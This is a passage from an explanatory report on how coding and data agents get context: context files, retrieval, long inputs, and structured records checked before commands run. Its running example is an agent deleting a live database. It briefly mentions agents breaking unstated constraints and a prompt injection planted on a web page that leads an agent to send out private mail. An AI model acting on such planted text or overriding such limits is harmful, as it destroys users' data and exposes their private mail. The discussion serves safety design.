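| About right | `billing_2019` takes live payments, because we rolled back from `billing_v2` in spring. Names don't show which database is live, so check recent connections before deleting one. Make a fresh backup first, and ask if more than one database fits the request. | The opening sentence will become false if the company migrates again. |

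The last entry is the longest, which is consistent with Anthropic's advice to provide the minimal set of information that fully describes the desired behaviour. Anthropic adds that minimal does not necessarily mean short. The sentence about live payments is the most useful now and the most likely to go out of date. After another migration, it would be as outdated as the wiki page, but the harness would deliver it with every task. The instruction to check recent connections would still be right.

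For context files, Anthropic suggests describing the project briefly, using most of the space for "gotchas" that an agent could not easily discover, and leaving out whatever the model can see in the project's files. Gloaguen and colleagues similarly recommend including only requirements that the project's other documentation doesn't cover.

Anthropic proposes starting with a minimal prompt and the best available model, then adding instructions to correct the failures that appear in testing. But testing rarely reveals a missing prohibition, so the team would have to write the rule about backups in advance.

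Anthropic has reversed its advice on examples. Its earlier guide strongly recommends a few varied examples of good behaviour, while its 2026 article says that examples of tool use confine its newest models to a narrow range of approaches. Anthropic gives no measurements for either claim. Both pieces of advice may be right for the models they describe, but a team can't tell from the articles alone which suits its own work.

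### What a context file costs to load

Claude Code loads the project's main context file at the start of every session, whether or not the task needs it. Since the harness sends the input again at every step, a file of $n$ tokens adds about

$$n \times k$$

tokens of reading to a task of $k$ steps. The developers' files that Gloaguen and colleagues studied averaged 641 words, or roughly 850 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took about 45 steps per task with these files, so it processed some 38,000 tokens of project guidance each time. Providers usually charge much less for repeated text that they have stored, which keeps the direct cost low.

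The indirect cost can be larger, because the file changes what the agent does. Sonnet 4.5 took 11% more steps with a developer's file than without one and cost 13% more, so its cost per step hardly changed. GPT-5.2 took 12% more steps but cost 42% more, partly because it used about a fifth more reasoning tokens. Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear relationship between a file's length and the cost of a run, and they attribute the extra cost mainly to agents following the files' instructions.

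### Trials of context files

Gloaguen and colleagues tested four agents, each a combination of harness and model, on two sets of programming tasks. The first set was SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks from 11 popular Python projects without context files. The researchers built the second set, which has 138 tasks from 12 less well-known Python projects whose developers had written context files. Each agent attempted every task both without a context file and with one that an AI model had generated by reading the project. It also attempted the 138 tasks with the developers' files. An attempt succeeded if the finished code passed every test that the researchers had held back.

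| Success on the 138 tasks | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Generated files lowered average success by about 2 points on these tasks and by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite. Neither drop was statistically significant, but the files raised costs by 23% and 20%. The developers' files raised success by 2.4 points and costs by about 19%. That gain in success could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), but the p-value implies a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way, so the real gain could also be 5 or 6 points.

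The developers' files beat the generated ones by 4.2 points. Gloaguen and colleagues put the margin at 7%, which matches the table only as a relative difference. The p-value of 0.038 is fairly modest evidence, since this was one of four comparisons.

Descriptions of a project's layout seem to waste space in context files. Eight of the 12 developers' files had one, as did nearly all the files that three of the four models generated, but having a file did not help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps. GPT-5.1 mini took longer with one because it searched for the file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, when the text was already in its input.

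Practical instructions had a much stronger effect on behaviour. When the file mentioned the package manager uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. For tools specific to one project, the figures were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05. This matters more to the engineer than the success rates do, because it suggests that agents follow the instructions in a context file. But an instruction to use a particular tool is easy to follow, and an agent that is stuck on a problem may not respect a prohibition as reliably.

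Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller trial with newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. The agents worked on 17 tasks from three Python projects, two of which only Codex attempted. They received no guidance, the full context file, or a short hint to consult a set of reference pages in the project folder. With three attempts at each combination, this gave 288 scored runs:

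| Guidance | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full context file | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Reference pages to consult | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is significant, but a trial this small could miss a large effect. Khatri calculates that the trial would detect a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time, and that detecting one of 10 points reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. Most tasks were also too easy or too hard for guidance to matter, since the agent always passed or always failed them.

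Khatri argues that the files don't help because agents fail for lack of skill rather than knowledge. Khatri bases this on four tasks in which the agent's code failed only a few tests. In one, the program had to refresh a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. Khatri reran two of the four tasks with and without guidance, and the context file never turned a failing task into a passing one.

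Four cases are very few, and not all of them fit the argument. Khatri labels the gap in one of them "exact behavioral specification", which sounds more like information missing from the request. The projects' developers wrote their files for general use, so the files were unlikely to contain the specific fact each task needed. Khatri accepts that a file written for a particular task might still help.

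### When guidance saves work

One of Khatri's three projects has a context file warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with it, and 1.67 times when the same text was supplied as a page to consult. The average attempt took 2,689, 2,066 and 2,032 seconds, respectively. The warning is a good example of useful context because an agent could otherwise learn how long the suite takes only by waiting. But the count of test runs comes from only four tasks, one of which showed a slight change in the opposite direction (p = 0.25), and Khatri noticed the pattern only after the main analysis. Codex did not save time in the same way.

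Khatri also describes a 2026 study by Lulla and colleagues, who found that context files made Codex agents work faster and produce less text. This seems to contradict the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues measured. Khatri suggests that the two studies used different families of agent, and describes the agents in Gloaguen and colleagues' larger trial as Claude-family. But two of the four agents in that trial ran GPT models in Codex, and both cost more with a context file.

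The contents of the files are a more plausible explanation. An agent does less work if a file warns it about slow tests and more if the file instructs it to test thoroughly. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the sections on testing from the generated files, GPT-5.2's cost on the 138 tasks fell by 21%, and its success rate went from 68.1% to 66.7%, a change well within chance. If the contents are the explanation, an average effect of context files on cost means little unless we know what instructions the files contained.

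### Why missing constraints matter in other experiments

In AM-Bench, agents that did not receive the constraints broke them in nearly every run. Removing one sentence can do this much damage even though adding a whole file helps little, probably because the experiments differ in what the agent already knew and in what counted as success.

Many of the original descriptions of the 138 tasks were too vague to test, and some were empty, so Gloaguen and colleagues had an AI agent write new ones, using the accepted solution as a guide. For a new feature, the description had to specify the inputs, outputs, error handling and exact wording of any messages. The researchers checked that the descriptions did not give away the solutions. The new descriptions left few gaps for a context file to fill.

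They also tried the same rewriting on SWE-bench tasks. Without any context file, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen3-30B-Coder's from 30.3% to 46.9%. Both gains are several times larger than the average gain from the developers' files. The agent that wrote the descriptions had seen the solutions, so some of the improvement may come from hints in the descriptions that the researchers missed. Even so, the results suggest that written specification can help a lot when it concerns the specific task.

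The main trial on SWE-bench Lite used the original descriptions, so rewriting does not explain why generated files failed to help there. A likelier reason is that the model generating the file could read only the project, which the agent doing the task could also read. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by deleting all the other documentation from the 138 tasks' projects. With that documentation gone, three of the agents did 2.7% better on average with a generated file than without one. This fits Qiu's definition, in which the value of a piece of context depends on what the model already has.

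The scoring matters at least as much, because hidden tests check whether code works, and following a rule about what the agent may not touch usually doesn't affect that. Gloaguen and colleagues also edited the tests for 25 of the 138 tasks to remove requirements they considered too specific, such as a particular error message. This was fair to agents with a different but valid solution. But if a project's context file had specified how to word errors, the trial would have given no credit for following that instruction.

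Suppose the engineer's company rehearses the deletion of `billing_v2` 100 times with a context file that requires a fresh backup and 100 times without the file. The agent makes the backup in all 100 runs with the file and in five of the runs without it. A test that checks only whether `billing_v2` is gone would show 100% success in both conditions, and the company might conclude that the file was useless. In AM-Bench, too, the completion rate hardly changed when constraints were missing. The trials of context files did not measure compliance with local rules, so they don't conflict with the experiments on missing constraints.

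### What a fair trial would measure

A fair trial would use tasks that each depend on a fact or rule that appears neither in the request nor anywhere else the agent can look. It would give agents several versions of the context:

| Version | What it would test |
|---|---|
| No context file | How often agents guess right or ask |
| A file with the decisive fact | Whether the fact helps |
| The same file without that fact | Whether any change comes from the extra text alone |
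| The fact in the user's request, with no file | Whether it matters where the agent receives the fact |
| A file with an outdated version of the fact | How much harm a badly maintained file does |

The trial would measure completion and compliance separately, along with the cost of each run and the number of questions the agent asked. It would also need tasks to which the rule doesn't apply. Without them, an agent that read "ask before deleting a database" and then asked before deleting a temporary file would look safe, even though it was wasting the engineer's attention.

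Such a trial would need about 95 different tasks for each version it compared to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3.9% to 15.8% of runs, like the one Qu and colleagues found. Detecting a rarer mistake, such as the loss of a live database once in 500 runs, would take thousands of tasks.

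## Supplying context by retrieval and long inputs

A context file has room for only a few facts, and someone has to decide in advance which ones every task will need. Retrieval waits for a request, then searches the company's documents for text that matches it. Some context windows now hold a million tokens, so a small company could also skip the search and give the model every document it has.

### How retrieval works

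Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, used a typical procedure:

1. Divide the documents into pieces, in this case of 256 words each.
2. Run every piece through an embedding model, which turns it into a vector. This is a list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists.
3. When a question arrives, turn it into a vector in the same way.
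4. Compare that vector with the stored ones and take the best matches, in this case three.
5. Insert those passages into the model's input ahead of the question, with the best match closest to it.

The model's weights stay the same, so a new document becomes usable as soon as the software has indexed it. But dividing documents into pieces for indexing can separate a statement from its correction. If a wiki page lists `billing_2019` as retired and corrects this 300 words later, a search may return only the piece with the original statement.

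A common way to compare vectors is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q, p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{|q|\,|p|}$$

Here $q$ is the vector of the query and $p$ that of a passage. The score is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose that the engineer's agent searches for "policy on deleting the old billing database", that this gives $q = (2, 2, 1)$, and that the store holds three passages:

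| Passage | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Migration policy, March: "Delete the old billing database, `billing_2019`, after the move to `billing_v2`." | (6, 3, 2) | 20/21 = 0.95 |
| Backup policy, still in force: "Make a fresh backup before deleting any database." | (2, 1, 2) | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| Incident note, April: "Checkout failed after the move, so payments are back on the 2019 server." | (2, 3, 6) | 16/21 = 0.76 |

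For the migration policy, the numerator is 2×6 + 2×3 + 1×2 = 20, and the vectors have lengths 3 and 7. If the software inserts the two highest-scoring passages, the agent receives an instruction to delete the live database and a reminder to back it up first. The score doesn't depend on whether a document is still in force, so the outdated policy ranks first because it closely resembles the query, and the note that cancels it ranks last because it doesn't mention policies or deletion.

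Filtering by date would remove the March policy, but it would also remove old policies that still apply. Marking a document as superseded when something replaces it is more reliable, but someone has to remember to do it. Qiu's list of what a store needs includes version records and checks for stale entries. Inserting all three passages would also help, since a careful model could identify the April note as the later one. Retrieved text can also be false from the start, or an attacker may have planted it to mislead the agent.

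### Search directed by the agent

The results of a single search depend heavily on the wording of the query. An agent that can search repeatedly might read the March policy and then search for whether the move was finished.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to search this way. The model reasons in writing and can put a query between special markers. The software then runs the query, adds the results to the input and lets the model continue. This repeats until the model answers or reaches a step limit. Training rewards the model only if its final answer matches the correct one. The training updates exclude the retrieved words because the model didn't write them.

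On seven sets of factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter model did 41% better on average than with standard retrieval methods, and a 3-billion-parameter model did 20% better. These are relative gains, so a 41% gain would raise a score of 30% to about 42%. Qiu points out that the method changes the model's training and the computing it uses per answer as well as the evidence it receives, so the gains can't be attributed to better context alone.

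Qiu notes, however, that rewarding only the final answer does not distinguish useful queries from useless ones along the way, which can discourage informative questions. It also requires an answer key. Trivia questions come with one, but the engineer's company would have to write its own and include cases where the first plausible document is wrong. Without such cases, an agent could learn to stop at the March policy.

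A simple formula can search a large collection more accurately than an agent. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) compares BM25 with an agent that explores a collection of files. BM25 is a much older method that scores passages by the query words they contain, giving rare words more weight. The agent was more accurate on small collections, the two were equally accurate at roughly 10 million tokens, and BM25 led at every larger size tested. BM25's cost per query hardly changed as the collection grew, while the agent's kept rising. Most small companies' documents probably total fewer than 10 million tokens. Keyword search can also miss relevant passages that use different words. A search for `billing_2019` would miss the April note, which mentions only "the 2019 server".

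### Notes and summaries

An agent that works on a project for weeks can also keep notes on what it has learned, which the harness loads or searches in later sessions. Qiu's example is OpenClaw, a personal assistant that writes lasting notes just before it compacts a long conversation.

Notes preserve only what seemed important when they were written, as it stood then. An agent that wrote "`billing_2019` is retired" during the migration week would misinform every later session until something corrected the note. An error in a stored note can therefore do more damage than the same error in one conversation. Notes can also contain private information, so Qiu recommends tracking where each entry came from and being able to undo or delete it.

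According to Qiu, summaries of a long history tend to lose exceptions, the sources of claims, and the link between an action and its result. For example, a summary might shorten "deleted the old test database with permission" to "deleted the old test database", and an agent reading it later could conclude that such deletions don't need permission.

Cursor, which makes a coding agent, trains its model to write better summaries by rewarding it when it finishes the task. That should teach the model to keep the information it needs to finish. It should do much less to teach the model to keep prohibitions, because agents in AM-Bench finished just as often when the constraints were missing. This is an inference from how the reward works, not a measured result. A team could test it by stating a rule about backups at the start of a long session and checking whether each summary includes the rule.

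### What a larger store adds

Shao and colleagues built a store of 1.4 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, and measured how models improved as they could search more of it. On two sets of factual questions, accuracy rose steadily with the size of the store. A model with 7 billion parameters and fewer than 100 billion tokens to search did better than a model with 13 billion parameters and no store. The gains were less impressive on tests that need more reasoning. On medical exam questions, only the weakest model clearly benefited from a larger store, perhaps because the store contained few medical papers.

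Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) also found in *Less LLM, More Documents* that a larger document collection could often match the gain from a larger model, although the returns diminished. Their analysis suggests that this happened because larger collections contained the answer more often, not because models got better at using the passages.

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained their own models, which let them control the training data. The models had between 30 million and 3 billion parameters. A retrieval store with one token per parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain from retrieval, and making the store up to 20 times larger added little. Shao and colleagues saw no such levelling off, but they plotted store size on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the size by the same factor. A steady rise on that scale still means that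 each added document helps less than the last.

Singh and colleagues also compared a store of new documents with one made from the model's own training data. The training data gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of the new documents, so much of the benefit of retrieval in these tests comes from supplying material the model was trained on but cannot recall reliably. A store of public documents, however large, would add nothing about the rollback, while one short note from the team could be decisive.

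### How well models use long inputs

If the engineer's company put all its documents into the input, no search could leave out the April note, but the model would still have to find it there. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues showed that models often failed at this. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) reports that accuracy in that study was highest when the relevant text was at the beginning or end of the input and fell by more than 30% when it was in the middle. The models tested included GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, all long obsolete.

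*General Decision Models* (2026) found the same pattern in two much newer language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. On inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, both were least accurate when the decisive sentence was near the middle. This is why step 5 of the procedure above puts the best match next to the question.

Length matters as well as position. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models on inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median loss of accuracy at the longer length was 10.4 percentage points, although one model lost nothing. Most models also invented more answers about things the documents did not contain. GLM 4.5 Air's rate of invented answers rose from 3.4% to 12.4%.

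In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also tested 26 models, on inputs of up to a million tokens. They gave each model one combined score for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and another for lengths up to a million. The second score averaged 24.3% lower. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 8.5%, while GLM-4.7 without reasoning lost 60.5%. When an input was too long for a model's window, the researchers cut out the middle, so some of the largest losses may come from text the model never received.

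The averages combine scores that differ widely by kind of task. GPT-5.2 fell from 88 to 47 at finding specific text but still scored 98 at learning a task from examples in the input. Gemini 3.1 Pro similarly scored 50 at finding text and 98 at learning from examples.

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on inputs of 512,000 tokens and found that they had almost no trouble recalling a fact stated in the input. *ATLAS* found steep losses, but on a harder test, in which the model had to find a particular one of eight similar items hidden in the input. The company's documents resemble that harder test, because many pages mention billing databases and only a few are current.

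The models did much worse at what Yen and colleagues call state tracking, or working out how things stand after a long series of changes. In one task, the model reads a list of thousands of swaps between cups and has to work out where the balls end up. In another, it reads a list of changes to a program and has to give a few lines of the final version. On three of the six tasks of this kind, the leading models were often no better than a simple strategy such as guessing. In a separate test on smaller open models, raising the limit on reasoning from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped, but raising it to 32,000 didn't help further.

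Using the company's records to find out which database is live is partly a state-tracking problem. The records might describe the creation of one database, the move to another, the rollback and dozens of smaller changes, and missing one of them could reverse the answer. Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code, so an agent with tools would probably do better than these scores suggest. It could also avoid the problem by checking the server to see which database has connections now.

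For the models tested in 2026, the size of the effect depends mostly on the task. A model can usually find one distinctive sentence in half a million tokens, but it is much less reliable at picking the right one of several similar statements or working out the current state of things from a long history. Newer flagship models have since come out and may well do better.

### When a document contradicts what the model learned

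Even a model that finds the April note may not treat it as correct, because the model learned in training that a higher version number usually means a newer database, and the note implies the opposite.

*M4-RAG* (2025) contains some evidence of such conflicts. It tested retrieval on questions that combine text and images, with models of different sizes. Retrieval helped smaller models, but the largest did as well or better without it. The paper concludes that strong learned knowledge increasingly competes with retrieved evidence. The retrieved material may also have been poor, in which case ignoring it was right. Models can also rely too much on retrieved text. In Setiawan's experiment with planted errors, small models often repeated a false answer from a passage.

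Neither source should always win, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that the version-number convention holds in 95% of companies, so that before reading anything, a model should give `billing_2019` a 5% chance of being live. The note implies that it is live, and notes like this are right 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{2019 live} \mid \text{note}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 32\%$$

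One fairly reliable note raises the chance from 5% to 32%, so a model that still has doubts is reasoning correctly. A second, independent note would raise it to 81%, but a copy of the first would add nothing. A connection log that is right 99.9% of the time would, by itself, raise the chance from 5% to 98%. A 32% chance of destroying the payment records is far too high to justify deleting anything, so the model should respond to the conflict by checking the log.

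### Curated medical sources and stronger models

Medicine is a test of whether retrieving from carefully chosen sources can make up for a weaker model. OpenEvidence answers doctors' questions and cites its evidence. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* describes it as using retrieval over curated sources. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* says that OpenEvidence and its competitor UpToDate Expert AI both draw only on clinical sources.

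In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues published a comparison of these two tools with three general models in *Nature Medicine*. They used 500 exam questions (MedQA), 500 tasks from a collection called HealthBench, and 100 real queries from doctors at a New York hospital. Twelve doctors rated the answers to the real queries from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, gives the results:

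| | MedQA | HealthBench | Real queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models did better on every measure, but this does not show that a curated source fails to compensate for a weaker model. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* explains that the makers of the clinical tools do not disclose which models they use. The clinical tools may have had weaker models, worse searches, or instructions that made their answers less helpful. Oermann and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which of these explains the result.

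Refusals may also have affected the scores. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the real queries, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models. If the doctors gave every refusal the lowest score, UpToDate's other answers averaged about 3.68, roughly level with the general models. Refusing may be the correct response when a tool's sources contain no answer.

The exam scores are weaker evidence than the ratings of real queries. According to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, the study's reviewers objected that general models had seen the answers to the public tests in training, so the researchers added the real queries. The exam results are also out of date. By September 2026, TechTarget was reporting scores above 99% for newer general models and 100% for a new OpenEvidence model, so the models' scores can barely differ.

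OpenEvidence called for a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. Oermann stood by the study and its disclosures. A second study soon reached the opposite result. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 doctors compared pairs of answers to 620 questions in their own specialties. The general models were Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, all with web search. OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points for accuracy and 38.8 points for the quality of its sources.

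That study has weaknesses of its own. The questions came from OpenEvidence's users, and the company ran the survey. Only 1.2% of the doctors it contacted completed the evaluation. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among doctors without an account.

The two studies disagree even on HealthBench, which both used. OpenEvidence was far behind in the first study and ahead by 14.1 points on accuracy in the second, so the source of the questions cannot fully explain the disagreement. A panel of AI models graded the HealthBench answers in the first study, while doctors chose between them in the second. That may not explain the difference either, since Feng and colleagues found that AI judges mostly agreed with doctors about which system was best. The studies also used different versions of most of the systems.

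A cleaner test would run the same model with and without the curated library, do the same with a stronger model, and have the same doctors grade all the answers. Neither study did this, but they do show that people can't judge a system by whether it has a specialist source. A system with good sources may still use them badly. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study in which OpenEvidence recommended a dangerously high drug dose and misread research.

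The questions in both comparisons were also mainly about general medicine, which large models' training data covers extensively, unlike a hospital's own routines. Oermann and colleagues caution that complex local workflows could produce different results.

### Will better models make retrieval less important?

Qiu predicts that help with encoding and selecting information will often become less useful as models improve, while access to current facts will stay useful. Models should learn to do much of the document splitting, passage ordering and summarising that hand-written rules do now. The prediction draws on Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that general learning methods tend to overtake hand-built ones.

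A simple model shows how both could happen. Suppose that an agent succeeds only if the decisive fact is reachable, the system selects it, and the model uses it. The chance of success is then the product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{success}) = r \times s \times u$$

Here $r$ is the chance that the fact is reachable, $s$ the chance that the system selects it if it is, and $u$ the chance that the model then uses it. With invented numbers for two models:

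| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable, $r$ | 50% | 50% |
| Selected, $s$ | 80% | 95% |
| Used, $u$ | 60% | 95% |
| Success | 24% | 45% |
| Gain from perfect selection | 6 points | 2 points |
| Gain from complete access | 24 points | 45 points |

In this example, access becomes almost twice as valuable with the stronger model, because that model uses more of the facts it can reach.

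The evidence on selection is mixed. In its favour, Ning and colleagues found that very large models gained less from a bigger collection than mid-sized ones did, and the largest models in *M4-RAG* gained nothing from retrieval. But those tests used public knowledge, so the larger models may already have known more of the answers. Singh and colleagues, whose largest model was tiny by current standards, got different results depending on the measure. Retrieval raised the probability of the right answer more for smaller models, but it raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions more for larger ones.

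Other results suggest that hand-built methods for selecting context will remain useful for some time. In very large collections, a decades-old keyword formula beats an agent's own search. Recent models also overlook text in the middle of their input, and most become less accurate as the input gets longer, so choosing and ordering passages still helps.

The part of the prediction about access is much more likely to hold, since it follows from the argument about the two companies with identical inputs. How often tasks depend on such facts is a separate question. A stronger model will sometimes infer from clues facts that a weaker one must be given.

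None of these studies compares weaker and stronger models on tasks that depend on private, current facts, as a direct test would. Until a study does, the engineer's company has better reason to give the agent read access to the connection logs than to perfect how it divides up the wiki.

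## Supplying context as structured inputs and declared operating limits

Access to the connection logs helps only if the agent reads them and draws the right conclusion. A company can rely less on the agent doing so by putting the important facts into fixed fields, which ordinary software can check before a command runs. It can also restrict the agent to environments where a misreading would do little harm.

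### From a sentence to a record

The engineer's request looks very different as a record:

| Field | In the request | In the completed record | What software can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | "Clear out" | Delete the whole database | Whether the agent may delete databases |
| Exact object | "The old database" | `billing_v2` | Whether exactly one database has this name |
| Environment | Nothing | Production server | Whether the server's own settings agree |
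| Owner | Nothing | Billing team | Whether the company's register agrees |
| Reversibility | Nothing | Recoverable from today's backup | Whether that backup exists and can restore the data |
| Authority | An engineer sent the message | The engineer's approval of this one deletion | Whether the approval names the same action and object |

The request leaves three fields empty and two vague. These gaps are hard to see in the original sentence because it reads well without the missing facts. An empty field is obvious, and software can stop the task until someone fills it, even if the model fails to detect the gap.

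An agent that fills in the form alone can still get the facts wrong. It can enter `billing_2019` as the exact object as readily as it would have typed the command, and the name will pass the check because the database exists. The PocketOS agent would presumably have entered "staging" as the environment. The engineer should therefore supply the object and the authority, and software should read the environment, owner and backup from the systems that hold them.

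### Checking attributes before a command runs

Computer security has long used fields like these to decide who may do what. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) defined attribute-based access control for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as a method in which software compares the attributes of a request with a written policy. The attributes describe the subject making the request, the requested action, the object of that action and sometimes conditions in the environment.

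Ji and colleagues based the three axes of UnderSpecBench on this model. Vague intent leaves the action unclear, a vague target leaves the object unclear, and the blast radius changes the environment. The subject never varies, because the agent always acts for an authorized user.

The engineer's company might allow an agent to delete a production database only under three conditions:

$$\text{team}(s) = \text{owner}(o), \qquad n(o) = 0, \qquad b(o) < 24$$

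Here $s$ is the subject, $o$ the object, $n(o)$ the number of connections to it in the past 30 days, and $b(o)$ the age of its newest backup in hours. With invented figures, the two databases would give these results:

| | `billing_2019` | `billing_v2` |
|---|---|---|
| Requester's team owns it | Yes | Yes |
| Connections in 30 days | 41,200 | 0 |
| Age of newest backup | 3 hours | 2 months |
| Decision | Block | Block until someone makes a new backup |

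The software would protect `billing_2019` without any information about the rollback, even if the agent, the engineer and the wiki all described the database as retired. Ownership alone would not have been enough to protect it, since the billing team owns both databases.

Applying the same policy to prose is much less reliable. A program can easily test whether a count is zero, but it has to interpret a sentence like "tidy up the old one on the main box" to decide whether "the old one" is a database in use. Yang and colleagues tested language models as permission checkers, and the models approved most out-of-scope actions.

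A company could also check each command against a list of permitted targets, like the lists UnderSpecBench uses to score finished runs. But Ji and colleagues wrote those lists by hand for tasks whose answers they already knew, so the benchmark doesn't show how much work it would take to maintain one for a real company.

### How the Model Context Protocol presents tools and data

Many agents receive structured facts through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. The harness lists these tools for the model and calls them on its behalf. Servers can also provide data such as files, and may include when the data last changed.

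The protocol's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), includes this example of a weather tool:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | `get_weather_data` |
| Input | `location`: text, a city or zip code |
| Output | `temperature`: a number, in Celsius; `conditions`: text; `humidity`: a number, as a percentage |
| Returned record | `temperature`: 22.5; `conditions`: "Partly cloudy"; `humidity`: 65 |

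The server must return a record that matches the output description, and the client (the software on the model's side) should check the match. This check would catch a missing humidity value or the word "warm" in place of a temperature, but not a temperature in the wrong unit, such as Fahrenheit, because the value would still be a number. The record also lacks the time of the reading because the description has no field for it.

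A tool for the engineer's company could include the time. It might return this invented record:

```json
{
  "name": "billing_2019",
  "environment": "production",
  "owner": "billing team",
  "last_connection": "2026-12-04T10:14:00Z",
  "checked_at": "2026-12-04T10:16:00Z"
}
```

An agent that received this would know that something had used the database two minutes before the check.

A server can also intervene when a call looks wrong. It can return an error that explains the problem. In the specification's example, a travel tool rejects a past departure date and gives the current date. Or the server can request more information from the user and complete the call only after receiving a reply. A deletion tool could require the engineer to type the database's name every time, whether or not the model had detected an ambiguity.

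Tools can also carry labels, such as "read-only" or "destructive". By default, the Model Context Protocol assumes that an unlabeled tool may be destructive. A 2026 post on the protocol's blog says these labels are only hints. A server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway, so clients must not rely on labels from servers they have no reason to trust. The post recommends network controls or sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment) wherever a user needs a guarantee.

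A label also describes only one tool, while the risk may come from a combination of tools. A tool that searches email may be harmless by itself. If the agent can also read web pages and send messages, an attacker could plant instructions on a page that cause the agent to find private mail and send it out.

Mistakes in tool descriptions are common. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found that 3,449 of them, almost a third, gave wrong meanings for a tool's input parameters, and 3,093 did not describe what a tool returns.

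### Do structured inputs improve results?

Database questions are a convenient test because researchers can check the answers against known correct ones. Some companies define their business terms in a semantic layer. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) defines this layer as a formally specified mapping from concepts such as business metrics to database tables and columns, with limits on how queries may join and filter the data.

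Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, gave three models 100 questions about a retailer's data, stored in 25 tables. For each question, a model had one attempt to write a query in SQL, the standard database language. It received the table definitions, either alone or with a document of about 2,200 tokens explaining the company's terms and conventions. The researchers excluded one question because its reference query would not run.

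| Model | Definitions only | With the document | Questions gained | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

Without the document, models often added up daily stock counts, which gave totals about 1,000 times too large. They also took "last quarter" to mean the last quarter before today, although the data ended in 2009. These queries ran without errors, so a user would have had no warning.

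The gain is large, but both researchers work for Cube, which sells semantic layers. An AI model graded the answers, and the analyst who wrote the document may have seen early versions of the questions. More importantly, the document was ordinary prose, so the experiment measures the value of the definitions but doesn't test whether structure helps.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev also cite results from BIRD, an older set of database questions. Adding one sentence of background information to each question raised GPT-4's accuracy from 34.9% to 54.9% and human experts' accuracy from 72.4% to 93.0%, so the missing facts helped people about as much as they helped the model.

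Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, tested a layer that software enforces. The model chooses from a list of defined metrics and categories, and a program then writes the query. In the comparison condition, the model wrote its own SQL. Both approaches used the same 11 questions about an insurance company, 20 times each:

| | Model writes SQL | Model uses the semantic layer |
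|---|---|---|
| Original tables, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| Original tables, GPT-5.3 Codex | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| With three added data models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 98.2% |
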